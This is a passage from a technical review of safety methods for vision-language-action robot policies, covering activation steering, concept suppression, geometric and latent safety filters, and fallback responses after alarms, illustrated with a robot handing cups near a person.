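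In another simulated test, the robot had to keep its lift below 10 centimetres or raise the object by at least 20. The controller kept the policy within these limits much more often. Action clipping, which changes any command that would break the limit, also did well and needed only a 4-centimetre margin for the lower limit. When a designer can calculate the dangerous quantity from the robot's commands, there is little reason to control it through the activations.

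### What the controller guarantees

The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate ends up within the permitted range, but not that the robot behaves accordingly. The smallest shift leaves the estimate exactly on the bound, so if the probe's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the true value will be beyond the bound in half of the corrected cases. A designer could aim for a stricter bound, but would need to know how large the errors are after steering, when the activations may no longer resemble the probe's training data.

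A more basic problem is that the probe may read a quantity that has little influence on the action, in which case steering that quantity would barely change what the robot does.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the object named in an instruction while keeping the scene the same. On a set of LIBERO tasks, four policies still went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On real robot arms, π0.5 did so in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%. Yet linear probes on these two policies identified the newly named object almost perfectly, so the policies encoded the new target but usually did not act on it.

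A simple example shows how this can happen. Let x₁ be 1 if the instruction names the blue cup and −1 if it names the white one. Let x₂ be 1 in scenes where the blue cup was the usual target in training. Suppose the policy takes the blue cup whenever

0.05·x₁ + x₂

is positive. A probe can read x₁ perfectly, but when the instruction names the white cup, the sum is still 0.95, so the robot takes the blue one. A controller that moved x₁ from 1 to −1 would satisfy its probe and change nothing. It would have to push x₁ below −20 to change the choice, and such an extreme value could disrupt everything else the policy does.

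Policies can learn such weights because many robot datasets pair each scene with a single task, so the scene is enough to predict the right movement. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the instruction's representation depend more on the scene and less on the named object, although the object could still be read from the representation. They don't claim that this change caused the failures.

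Researchers have to change an activation and watch the robot to find out whether it controls behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, researchers recorded activations from the action expert during one task and copied them into the expert during another. Over 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, the resulting movements matched the recorded task better than the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. The effect was much weaker in GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%), so a method that works on one architecture may fail on another.

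The copied activations were tied to particular positions. On a real UR10e arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials with copied activations, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on nothing or picked up whichever block was there. At the cup table, steering with stored expert activations could send the gripper to where the cup used to be, even if the person's hand is now there.

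### Prohibitions and goal editing

The policies tested so far mostly ignore instructions that forbid an action. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that π0.5, when told not to do a task, completed it in 96.7% of 30 trials.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies the same problem in OpenVLA, using ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so only the instruction determines the goal. When told not to do a task, OpenVLA did it anyway in 95 of 120 episodes (79%) and stalled in the other 25. With ordinary instructions, it completed 78% of its tasks. The word "not" therefore had no detectable effect on the outcome, although a probe at layer 4 detected it perfectly. None of the ten instructions used for fine-tuning contained a negation, which probably explains part of the failure.

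They then tried to change the goal directly. First they located it by running the policy with one instruction and replacing some of its activations with those from a run with another. At layer 8, the instruction tokens determined nearly all of the first action value. From layer 16 on, most of this influence had moved to the last token of the prompt, from which OpenVLA produces its first action token.

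The table shows how often each change made the robot carry out another task. A fixed vector is the average difference between activations under two instructions, calculated from other episodes.

| Change | Layer | Episodes redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors added to the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors added later, or activations replaced once before the first action token | 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
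| Activations replaced at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Activations replaced at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The later changes failed because OpenVLA produces its action one token at a time. Replacing the last prompt token's representation at layer 16 changed the first action value almost completely but barely affected the next five. Each later action token can still attend to the original instruction, so the old goal continues to influence the action.

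Replacing the activations at every action token avoids this, but the replacements come from running the policy with the desired instruction, so a developer could just give the robot that instruction instead. The fixed vectors at layer 8 are more practical, but they failed in a third of the episodes, and the test covered only three pairs of tasks in one simulated scene.

Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. If an operator forbids moving the white cup, a separate program can store that rule and compare it with the goal the robot appears to be pursuing. The program may not have to read that goal from inside the policy. Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through an episode and tested which monitors could detect that the robot had not followed the change. Within pairs of tasks, a probe on OpenVLA's last layer reached an AUROC of 0.88,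 and a probe on separate image and text features reached 0.87.

### Fixed and feedback-controlled steering

Constant steering can be too weak at one moment and too strong at the next. An arm that should lift a cup higher on its way to a microwave has to come down again to fit through the door. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore measure the robot's height or speed at every step and adjust the steering strength. One version uses a PID controller, a standard method in engineering:

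strength = K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·(e − previous e).

Here e is the target minus the measured value. The first term responds to the current error, the second builds up when an error persists, and the third responds to changes in the error. If K_P is 4, K_I is 0.5 and an arm stays 0.2 metres too low, the first term contributes 0.8 to the strength and the second adds another 0.1 at every step. Another version uses reinforcement learning to choose the strength, with rewards for both the steered quantity and task success. It needs separate training for each task.

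The table shows the published results for OpenVLA, averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks. The aim was either to raise the gripper to twice its initial height or to increase its speed to 30 centimetres a second.

| Steering | Height (m) | Success when steering height | Speed (cm/s) | Success when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Strong and fixed | 0.76 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
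| PID feedback | 0.79 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |
| Learned feedback | 0.79 | 73.9% | 14.2 | 76.1% |

Feedback prevented the severe loss of task success that strong fixed steering caused, but it hardly changed the average height or speed. Babu and colleagues point out that these averages include the time the gripper spends low or still while grasping, but their measures of the higher and faster parts of the movement mostly changed little too. A feedback controller can correct an error only if its output reliably affects the measured quantity. Strong fixed steering lowered the average height and speed when it was meant to raise them, so these neurons may be a poor means of control however well the controller adjusts them.

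The results were better on a different set of simulated tasks, based on BridgeData V2. Learned feedback raised OpenVLA's average speed on these tasks from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres a second, still well below the target, and its success rate from 40% to 48.9%.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, use fixed steering to make the policy succeed more often. They record activations from successful and failed episodes and measure how much the activations vary in each direction. If λ is the variance in one direction and k is a constant, a filter fitted to those recordings keeps the share

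λ / (λ + k)

of the activation in that direction. Let p be this share for successful episodes and q the share for failed ones. In the simplest case, where both sets vary along the same directions, COAST combines them into

1 / (1/p + 1/(1 − q) − 1).

A direction with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 gets a combined share of 0.73. A direction with p and q both at 0.9 gets only 0.10, because it doesn't distinguish success from failure. COAST then mixes the filtered activation with the original one. If the filtered activation makes up 30% of the mix, the first direction keeps 92% of its strength and the second keeps 73%.

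With 15 recorded episodes per task, the best version of COAST raised π0.5's success rate on ten long LIBERO tasks from 43% to 80%. The starting rate is low because Miao and colleagues used a policy saved early in fine-tuning. A fully trained one would have produced too few failures. On seven simulated kitchen tasks, COAST also raised the success rate of a fully trained GR00T N1.5 from 59% to 75%.

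Despite these gains in task success, COAST could make a robot less safe near people. If a person's hand appears equally often in successful and failed episodes, a direction that responds to the hand would vary in both, so COAST would weaken it, as it weakens the second direction in the example.

### Suppressing unsafe concepts

Some methods look for dangerous ideas in the activations, wherever they came from. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models*, introduce SAFE-Dict, which works as follows:

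1. A language model writes instructions that each contain one concept, such as "gasoline" or "bowl", and gives the concept a harm score w between 0 and 1.
2. The robot's model processes these instructions, and the main direction in which its last-layer activations vary becomes the direction for that concept.
3. During operation, SAFE-Dict approximates the current activation as a sum of a few concept directions, each with a coefficient z.
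4. If the total Σw·z exceeds 0.85, it multiplies the coefficients of harmful concepts by 0.4 and rebuilds the activation from the result.

Suppose "gasoline" has a harm score of 1 and a coefficient of 0.9, and "stove" has a harm score of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.5. Multiplying each score by its coefficient and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so SAFE-Dict reduces the coefficient for gasoline to 0.36.

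Wen and colleagues tested SAFE-Dict on altered LIBERO tasks with instructions such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove. It reduced the share of harmful instructions carried out from 84.7% to 7.8%, while a safety prompt reduced it to 41.2%. On IS-Bench, which tests vision-language models that plan household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 27.3% to 72.5%, but overall task success fell from 66.5% to 59.2%.

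The score adds up concepts without representing how they relate. An instruction to take the gasoline can off the stove contains the same concepts as one to put it there, so both could trigger the intervention. The method also can't detect a hazard that isn't in the dictionary, and Wen and colleagues state that it doesn't handle perception failures or unexpected physical interactions. If glare makes the arm hit a person's wrist while moving an ordinary cup, a harmful concept may not be active.

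Rebuilding the activation is also risky, because it discards any information outside the dictionary. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and changed only OpenVLA's activations, replacing them with the autoencoders' reconstructions. The success rate fell from 68% to zero at layers 0 and 16, and to 34.8% at the last layer, although the reconstructions preserved over 90% of the variance. Replacing activations in π0.5 hardly affected its performance.

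An intervention can stop a robot from carrying out harmful instructions simply by breaking its ability to act. Tests of concept suppression on a VLA policy should therefore include harmless instructions in the same scenes and count unnecessary interventions. Jin and colleagues reduce the damage by adding only the difference between the autoencoder's edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation, which preserves information the autoencoder missed. Even then, changing single features barely affected π0.5's backbone, while the same kind of change made its action expert collapse.

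### Hazards that suit steering

Steering suits choices that last several seconds and have a few distinct options. The policy must already be able to carry out the safer option, and the safety layer needs another way to check what the robot is doing.

| Hazard at the cup table | Suitability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the wrong cup | Good | The policy can usually grasp either cup, and a camera can check the choice before the lift |
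| Grasping a hot cup by the rim | Fairly good | Steering makes handle grasps more common, but a check still has to catch the rest |
| Carrying out a forbidden task | Limited | Goal edits depend on the layer and the architecture, and a program outside the policy can enforce the rule |
| Lifting too high or moving too fast | Rarely needed | The designer can limit the commands directly |
| Coming too close to a person's hand | Poor | The distance changes continuously and has to stay above a minimum at every moment |

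Distance to a person is a poor target for steering, even if a probe can estimate it. Steering changes the robot's actions only when the policy produces a new chunk of them, and a moving hand can cross a 10-centimetre safety margin before the next chunk. A filter based on a control barrier function can instead check each command against a new distance measurement. Glare could also impair the policy and the probe at the same time.

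Buurmeijer and colleagues likewise recommend combining their method with filters on the robot's output. For example, steering could make the arm reach for the cup's handle, and a separate check could stop the arm from lifting the cup if the gripper had closed on the rim instead.

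## Limiting actions with filters that depend on learned perception

A safety filter can check every command against the distance between the gripper and a person's hand. At the cup table, cameras and neural networks measure that distance, so their errors pass into the filter. Some filters use learned perception only to locate obstacles, then apply ordinary geometry to the policy's commands. Latent safety filters instead work inside a learned representation, so they can cover hazards that are hard to describe geometrically, such as spills.

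### A geometric layer after the policy

*VLSA* leaves the policy unchanged and filters its output. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras measure the 3D positions of points on its surface. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points and places another ellipsoid around the gripper. The distance between the two ellipsoids is h in the control barrier condition that the filter enforces on each command.

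On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 alone completed 17.1% of episodes without a collision, compared with 68.9% with the filter. Average task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path. But on the long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. One likely reason is that the filter causes a distribution shift. To avoid an obstacle, it can lift the arm to heights that rarely occur in the training data, and the policy may then fail to resume the task.

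The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. The filter is proven to keep the gripper from touching the obstacle if the perception system picks the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real shapes. These conditions often failed, since 31% of episodes still had a collision. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector mislocated the obstacle. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre as likely errors, which could cut off a real part of the object, such as a cup's handle.

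The proof also assumes that the arm follows each velocity command immediately. VLSA sets α to 10, so with 5 centimetres of room the condition permits an approach at 0.5 m/s. The arm in the earlier braking example needs about 16 centimetres to stop from that speed, so α would have to be much smaller for that arm.

### Following moving obstacles with the policy's attention

A filter that locates the obstacle only once, at the start, can't protect a hand that moves later. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, which updates the position of every movable object 20 times a second. KNOWS treats all of these objects as obstacles except the one the robot is reaching for, since otherwise the robot could never grasp anything.

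To identify the target, KNOWS uses a single attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in each layer of the policy. The researchers compared the heads of π0.5 over four episodes and chose the one that attended most to the object the arm needed at that moment. During operation, each object gets the score

attention on the object / area of the object in the image,

with both quantities summed over recent frames. Dividing by area prevents a large object from winning just because it covers more patches. If the top two scores are too close, KNOWS exempts nothing and treats the whole scene as obstacles. OGAM uses similar information to raise an alarm, whereas KNOWS uses it to decide what the gripper may touch.

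The table compares KNOWS with a stand-in for VLSA that takes one obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The figures are percentages for π0.5, averaged over four sets of SafeLIBERO tasks with 50 episodes per task. The moving obstacle travels for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm, and then stops.

| Obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, fixed position | Collisions, KNOWS | Success without collision, no filter | Fixed position | KNOWS |
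|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | 87.6 | 17.8 | 23.6 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 59.9 |
| Still, in the arm's path | 77.0 | 23.9 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Moving | 76.3 | 70.8 | 26.9 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 55.8 |

When the obstacle moves, a filter that uses a fixed obstacle position is hardly better than no filter. KNOWS performs about as well with moving obstacles as with stationary ones, but it collides in more than a quarter of the episodes.

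Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the complete filter takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, mostly to find the objects and solve for the new command. The policy takes another 243 milliseconds for each chunk of eight actions, or about 30 per action, so the robot can keep its control rate only if the policy and the filter run in parallel. The attention updates only when the policy runs, so the choice of target may be up to 0.4 seconds old even though the object positions are current.

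KNOWS would have two further weaknesses at the cup table. It fits the ellipsoids only at the start of an episode, so a hand that enters later would have none. And if the attention falls on the wrong object, the filter exempts that object from protection. This is most likely when the policy is already going wrong, since the amount of early attention on the correct target separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.93 in 80 long episodes. A designer should therefore detect people separately and never let the attention signal exempt them.

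VLSA and KNOWS apply their filters only to the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit someone. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends this kind of filter to several parts of the arm. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints to a whole action chunk, but it assumes the obstacles' shapes and positions are known, so it does not solve the perception problem.

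### Latent safety filters

A distance between ellipsoids can't express the rule that the robot must not spill coffee. The spill depends on how full the cup is, how the liquid moves and how quickly the gripper tilts it. But a person can easily recognise a spill in an image, and a classifier can learn to do the same. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter on this basis. Its control step goes as follows:

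1. An encoder turns the camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that represents the scene.
2. A world model, a network trained on recordings of robot movements, predicts the next latent state z′ that would follow from the proposed action.
3. A value function V estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from z′.
4. If V(z′) is above a small margin, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, a learned safety policy replaces it with the action that it expects to keep the robot furthest from failure.

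The value function depends on a failure classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, which is negative when a failure such as a spill is visible. V satisfies

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)).

Suppose the cup is tilted but nothing has spilled, so ℓ(z) is 0.8. If continuing the movement leads to a value of −0.3 and slowing down leads to 0.2, then V(z) is min(0.8, 0.2), or 0.2. If every action leads to a negative value, V(z) is also negative, which means a spill is inevitable even though none is visible yet. The classifier thus corresponds to the constraint set in classical runtime assurance, and the value function corresponds to the safe set.

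The filter learns V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so it needs no real spills beyond those in the recordings. In a simulated test with blocks that could topple, V became negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, whereas the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real Franka arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The policies were small and imitation-learned, not VLAs, and the filter had its own DINOv2 encoder.

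The same filter worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The encoder probably represented these bags much like the familiar ones, but the world model had not been trained on how they move.

Developers can also adapt such filters to new hazards. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user provide an image of the outcome to avoid. The filter encodes the image and keeps the latent state from becoming too similar to it. In a simulated driving task, measuring similarity between the raw latents classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. Training a small network to extract the relevant features raised this to 94.2%. The method accepts only images of outcomes that appear in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates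 constraints stated in words, which would let an operator add a rule such as "keep the cup upright" without retraining the policy.

### When the world model is wrong

A latent safety filter can prevent only the failures that its world model predicts. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate this limit with a simulated car. Their training data contained no examples of the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When they used the world model to predict the result of driving into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place on the other side of the scene. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate the dangerous action as safe.

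Their remedy, UNISafe, treats predictions that the world model can't reliably make as failures. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures their disagreement as

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree on the odds. If each predicts a different narrow range, u is large, which suggests that the training data did not cover the situation. The filter replaces ℓ with

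min(ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)),

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration. The value function therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows percentages over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
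|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with total spread in place of disagreement | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. A version that used the total spread of the predictions prevented slightly more failures but left far more tasks unfinished, so separating model uncertainty from randomness makes the filter more useful. UNISafe also had fewer failures than the ordinary filter on a real arm that replayed 50 recorded collapses of a Jenga tower.

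The method assumes that no visual distractions appear during operation, so these results don't show how it would respond to glare. Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car crossing a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the filters that Cao and Bansal compared with their own let the car hit an obstacle.

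After each step, their filter instead measures the world model's error as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then evaluates V at the worst point within a radius q of the next prediction, and enlarges q when recent errors have been large. In the slippery patch, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time.

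A theorem limits how often the error can exceed the radius. Under the assumption that the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, the share of such steps is, with high probability, at most a target α, plus a tolerance from calibration, plus

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (T·λ),

where λ sets how quickly the filter adapts and T is the number of steps. With α at 0.1, λ at 0.05 and 200 steps, this last term is 0.095, so it nearly doubles the target. The theorem also allows the large errors to fall on the most dangerous steps. And because the filter has to observe an error before it can respond, it offers little protection when the first wrong prediction already leads to a collision.

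### What the encoder discards

Even a perfect value function can't respond to a hazard that the latent state omits. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two such problems. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether a failure is happening now, as when an ordinary camera can't measure a pan's temperature. In a prediction gap, the observations show the failure once it happens but don't provide enough information to predict it, as when the camera can't show whether a bottle is full. The cup table has both problems, because a camera may not show how hot the coffee is or how full the cup is.

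The encoder can also discard information that the image does contain. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter has to accept or refuse an action in both, so a cautious filter refuses many safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect from recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

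Suppose a recording contains 100 safe actions. The first cell has 60 of them and no unsafe ones, the second has 30 safe and 5 unsafe, and the third has 10 safe and 15 unsafe. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action has to refuse everything in the second and third cells, so it refuses at least 40% of the safe actions, and exactly 40% if it accepts everything in the first cell. The same counting argument proves the general case. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare encoders but does not limit every filter.

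Mootz and colleagues tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block was visible only to the camera. If a filter rejected an action, the ball braked. They calibrated every filter to accept 2% of unsafe actions. The table gives percentages.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the hazard | Goals reached |
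|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97 | 30.2 | 15.3 | 39 |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96 | 31.8 | 11.6 | 32 |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 7% when the filter used the separate encoder.

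All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, consistent with the calibration guarantee. But the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. It met the overall limit by catching the hazards that followed from the ball's own position and speed. At the cup table, a filter could meet its limit by preventing collisions with the table while missing many hazards to people's hands. A developer should therefore calibrate and test the filter separately for hazards that involve people.

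To check whether the encoders represented the block at all, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model distinguished none of the pairs, and the filter with the separate encoder distinguished 86%. The same test would be easy to run on a VLA policy's encoder, using images of the cup table that differ only in the hand's position.

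Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped in the maze, but *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that similar training helped a lot in a task with a cart on a track. The paper estimated how far safety could vary between states that share a latent, then calculated whether a guarantee for the latent could carry over to the real system. The calculation gave a usable bound for 29 of 30 encoders that had also learned to predict a safety quantity, but for none of 29 ordinary encoders. Yet 59 of the 60 encoders in the experiment kept the cart on the track. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't show that a guarantee exists, and a developer has to examine the encoder itself to find out.

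### What remains of the classical guarantee

A classical filter guarantees safety if its description of the world is accurate. The same is true of a filter that uses learned perception, but neural networks supply parts of the description that engineers would otherwise measure or derive.

| What the proof needs | Geometric filters such as VLSA and KNOWS | Latent safety filters |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | Positions and shapes from learned detectors and depth cameras | A latent state that may omit the hazard |
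| A model of motion | Known motion of the gripper | A learned world model |
| A definition of danger | Two ellipsoids that touch | A classifier trained on labelled images |
| A safe response | Changed command or emergency stop | Usually a learned safety policy |

Geometric filters keep more of the safety guarantee than latent-space filters because their errors are distances, which a developer can measure and offset with a wider safety margin. Errors in a latent state can't be measured as distances. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the assurance as covering only failures in the robot's "representation of the world", and their implementation has no formal guarantee.

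Mootz and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for a calibrated filter. The probability that it accepts an unsafe action stays below a chosen level if new unsafe actions are exchangeable with those used for calibration. Limiting the probability of leaving the safe set also requires a fallback that always works. In their maze, the fallback was braking, which they checked in 2,500 simulated runs. The limit applies to one action at a time. If 17% of proposed actions are unsafe, as in their recordings, accepting up to 2% of unsafe actions allows a risk of about 0.34% per proposed action, which can add up to about 20% over 60 actions. The planner's actions also differ from the random ones used for calibration, so even this figure may not hold in use.

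A designer can enforce a rule more firmly by limiting what the learned components decide. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) use a world model to predict the progress and collision risk of several candidate movements from a VLA policy or a planner. A separate shield, with fixed rules based on the robot's geometry, speed and braking, removes every candidate that breaks a constraint. The world model only ranks the remaining candidates, so its errors can't make the robot execute a movement that the shield forbids.

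On LIBERO's long tasks, this raised success by 7 percentage points over the shield alone, a statistically significant gain across 600 episodes. The gain over ranking without the shield was only 3 points and could be due to chance. The share of collisions that the predictor missed fell from 21% to 14%, which is still far too high for the predictor to be the main protection. The shield still depends on perception because it needs a correct estimate of which space is free.

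In the cup table example, a latent filter could help prevent spills while a geometric filter with an independent sensor keeps the arm away from the person. The latent filter's replacement actions would also have to pass the geometric check, because a movement that keeps the coffee in the cup could make the arm hit the person's hand.

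## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

A safety filter replaces the commands it rejects, but a monitor's alarm doesn't determine what the robot should do next. The table lists the main responses, starting with the one that relies most on the policy. The last column shows what the robot can still do if a failed camera caused the alarm.

| Response | What controls the next movements | With the camera out of action |
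|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | The policy, under a lower speed limit | Unsafe, because the policy still acts on the bad image |
| Replan sooner | The policy, using newer images | Unsafe for the same reason |
| Retreat and retry | A script, then the policy | The retreat can work from joint angles, but the policy can't resume |
| Reset and start again | A script or a person restores the scene, then the policy starts afresh | Possible only after someone has repaired the camera |
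| Call a person | The person | Works if the person has another view of the scene |
| Stop and stay stopped | The robot's motor controllers and brakes | Works if the robot can keep its balance and hold its load |

Gao and colleagues recommend that the robot try a series of fallbacks in order, skipping any that rely on the failed component. They also distinguish reaching a safe state from being able to finish the task. For example, an arm that has stopped safely may already have pushed the cup out of reach.

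### Slowing down, replanning and holding still

Slowing down gives every other safeguard more time. In the earlier braking example, halving the speed to 0.25 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 16 to about 7 centimetres. But slowing down doesn't redirect an arm that is heading for the wrong place.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer that varies its response with the fault. The layer uses the joint sensors and recent commands to predict how the gripper should move in the image, then compares this prediction with what the camera shows. Depending on the mismatch, it can slow the arm, execute fewer actions from each chunk, give the policy a repaired image or hold the arm still.

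Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, running 2,000 episodes per condition. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes two simpler responses for comparison.

| Response | No fault | Drifting actions | Images three frames late | Pattern over part of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 83.1 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.1 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Always replan sooner | 91.7 | 89.9 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
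| Hold still while images are old or repeated | 93.1 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 48.5 |

Replanning sooner worked almost as well as ActFovea when the commands drifted, because each new chunk started from a correct image. When the images were wrong, replanning sooner was worse than doing nothing. Holding still until the images were up to date failed completely under a constant delay, because the images were always late. A timestamp check that works well as an alarm can therefore be a poor rule for deciding when to move again.

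The large gain on covered images depends on how the test was designed. The covering pattern was fixed and appeared after a period of clean images, which ActFovea uses to estimate what lies underneath. Glare that moves with the sun would be harder to remove. When Yu and colleagues disabled the part that identifies the type of fault, success on covered images fell to 41.7%, below the rate with no response.

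When the image freezes, ActFovea stops the task and holds the arm still. In all 2,000 episodes with frozen images, the arm stopped within the test's limits, after an average of 2.0 more actions. Without the hold, the arm carried out an average of 259.2 more actions. Both counts start when ActFovea detects the fault, so they exclude any earlier movement.

Yu and colleagues call this outcome "safe failure", but they measured how little the arm moved, not whether it touched anything. They do not guarantee that it avoids collisions. The stop can also begin with one small reverse movement. Near a person, the robot should make that movement, like any other, only if it passes a separate distance check.

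### Retreating and trying again

If the arm has stalled beside the cup, moving it back a little may give the policy a better start. Anyone measuring the benefit has to account for chance, because π0.5's action chunks are partly random and the policy can fail and then succeed from the same starting state.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured this on four simulated tasks. They ran π0.5 from the same starting states with and without a correction, and ran it again without one as a placebo. The outcomes of three uncorrected runs from the same state differed in 39% to 60% of cases, depending on the task.

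The learned corrector is a small network that reads the robot's 14 joint angles and controls the arm for 40 steps before the policy resumes. Over 3,888 paired episodes, it clearly helped on only one task, hammering a block, where it raised the success rate from 54.0% to 67.5%. Of the failed episodes on that task, 63.5% succeeded after correction, but 43.2% also succeeded when re-run without it, so about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway.

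Sheng and colleagues compared the corrector with a script that moves the joints back towards where they were 120 steps earlier. When triggered only by a timer, the script raised success on the hammering task by 15.3 points. They detected no difference between the script and the corrector in either of two rounds of tests, but they don't claim that the two are equivalent, because the uncertainty often extended beyond the 5-point margin they had set in advance. Pausing the arm and letting the policy continue changed success by less than two points.

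An intervention can also spoil episodes that were going well. If b is the success rate without it, r the share of failures it rescues and s the share of successes it spoils, the change in the success rate is

r·(1 − b) − s·b.

For the corrector on the hammering task, this is 0.635·0.46 − 0.291·0.54, or 13.5 points. On a task of placing one object to the left of another, the scripted retreat spoiled more successes than a plain re-run did, by 12.6 points, though the estimate is imprecise.

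The re-run rate also suggests a simpler remedy, which is for the robot to recognise a failed attempt, put the objects back and start again. Sheng and colleagues calculate that this would add about 19.9 points on the hammering task. Starting again would be easy if the blue cup were still standing on the table, but not if it had smashed on the floor.

The script doesn't use a camera, so it can move the arm even when the image is black, but it has no information about where people are. It interpolates between two sets of joint angles instead of retracing the arm's path, so the arm may cross space it has not passed through before. At the cup table, an independent sensor would have to confirm that this space is empty.

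### How long a failing episode stays recoverable

A retreat can save an episode only if it comes early enough. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how early it must come by resetting a simulation to many points in the same episode and trying different responses from each.

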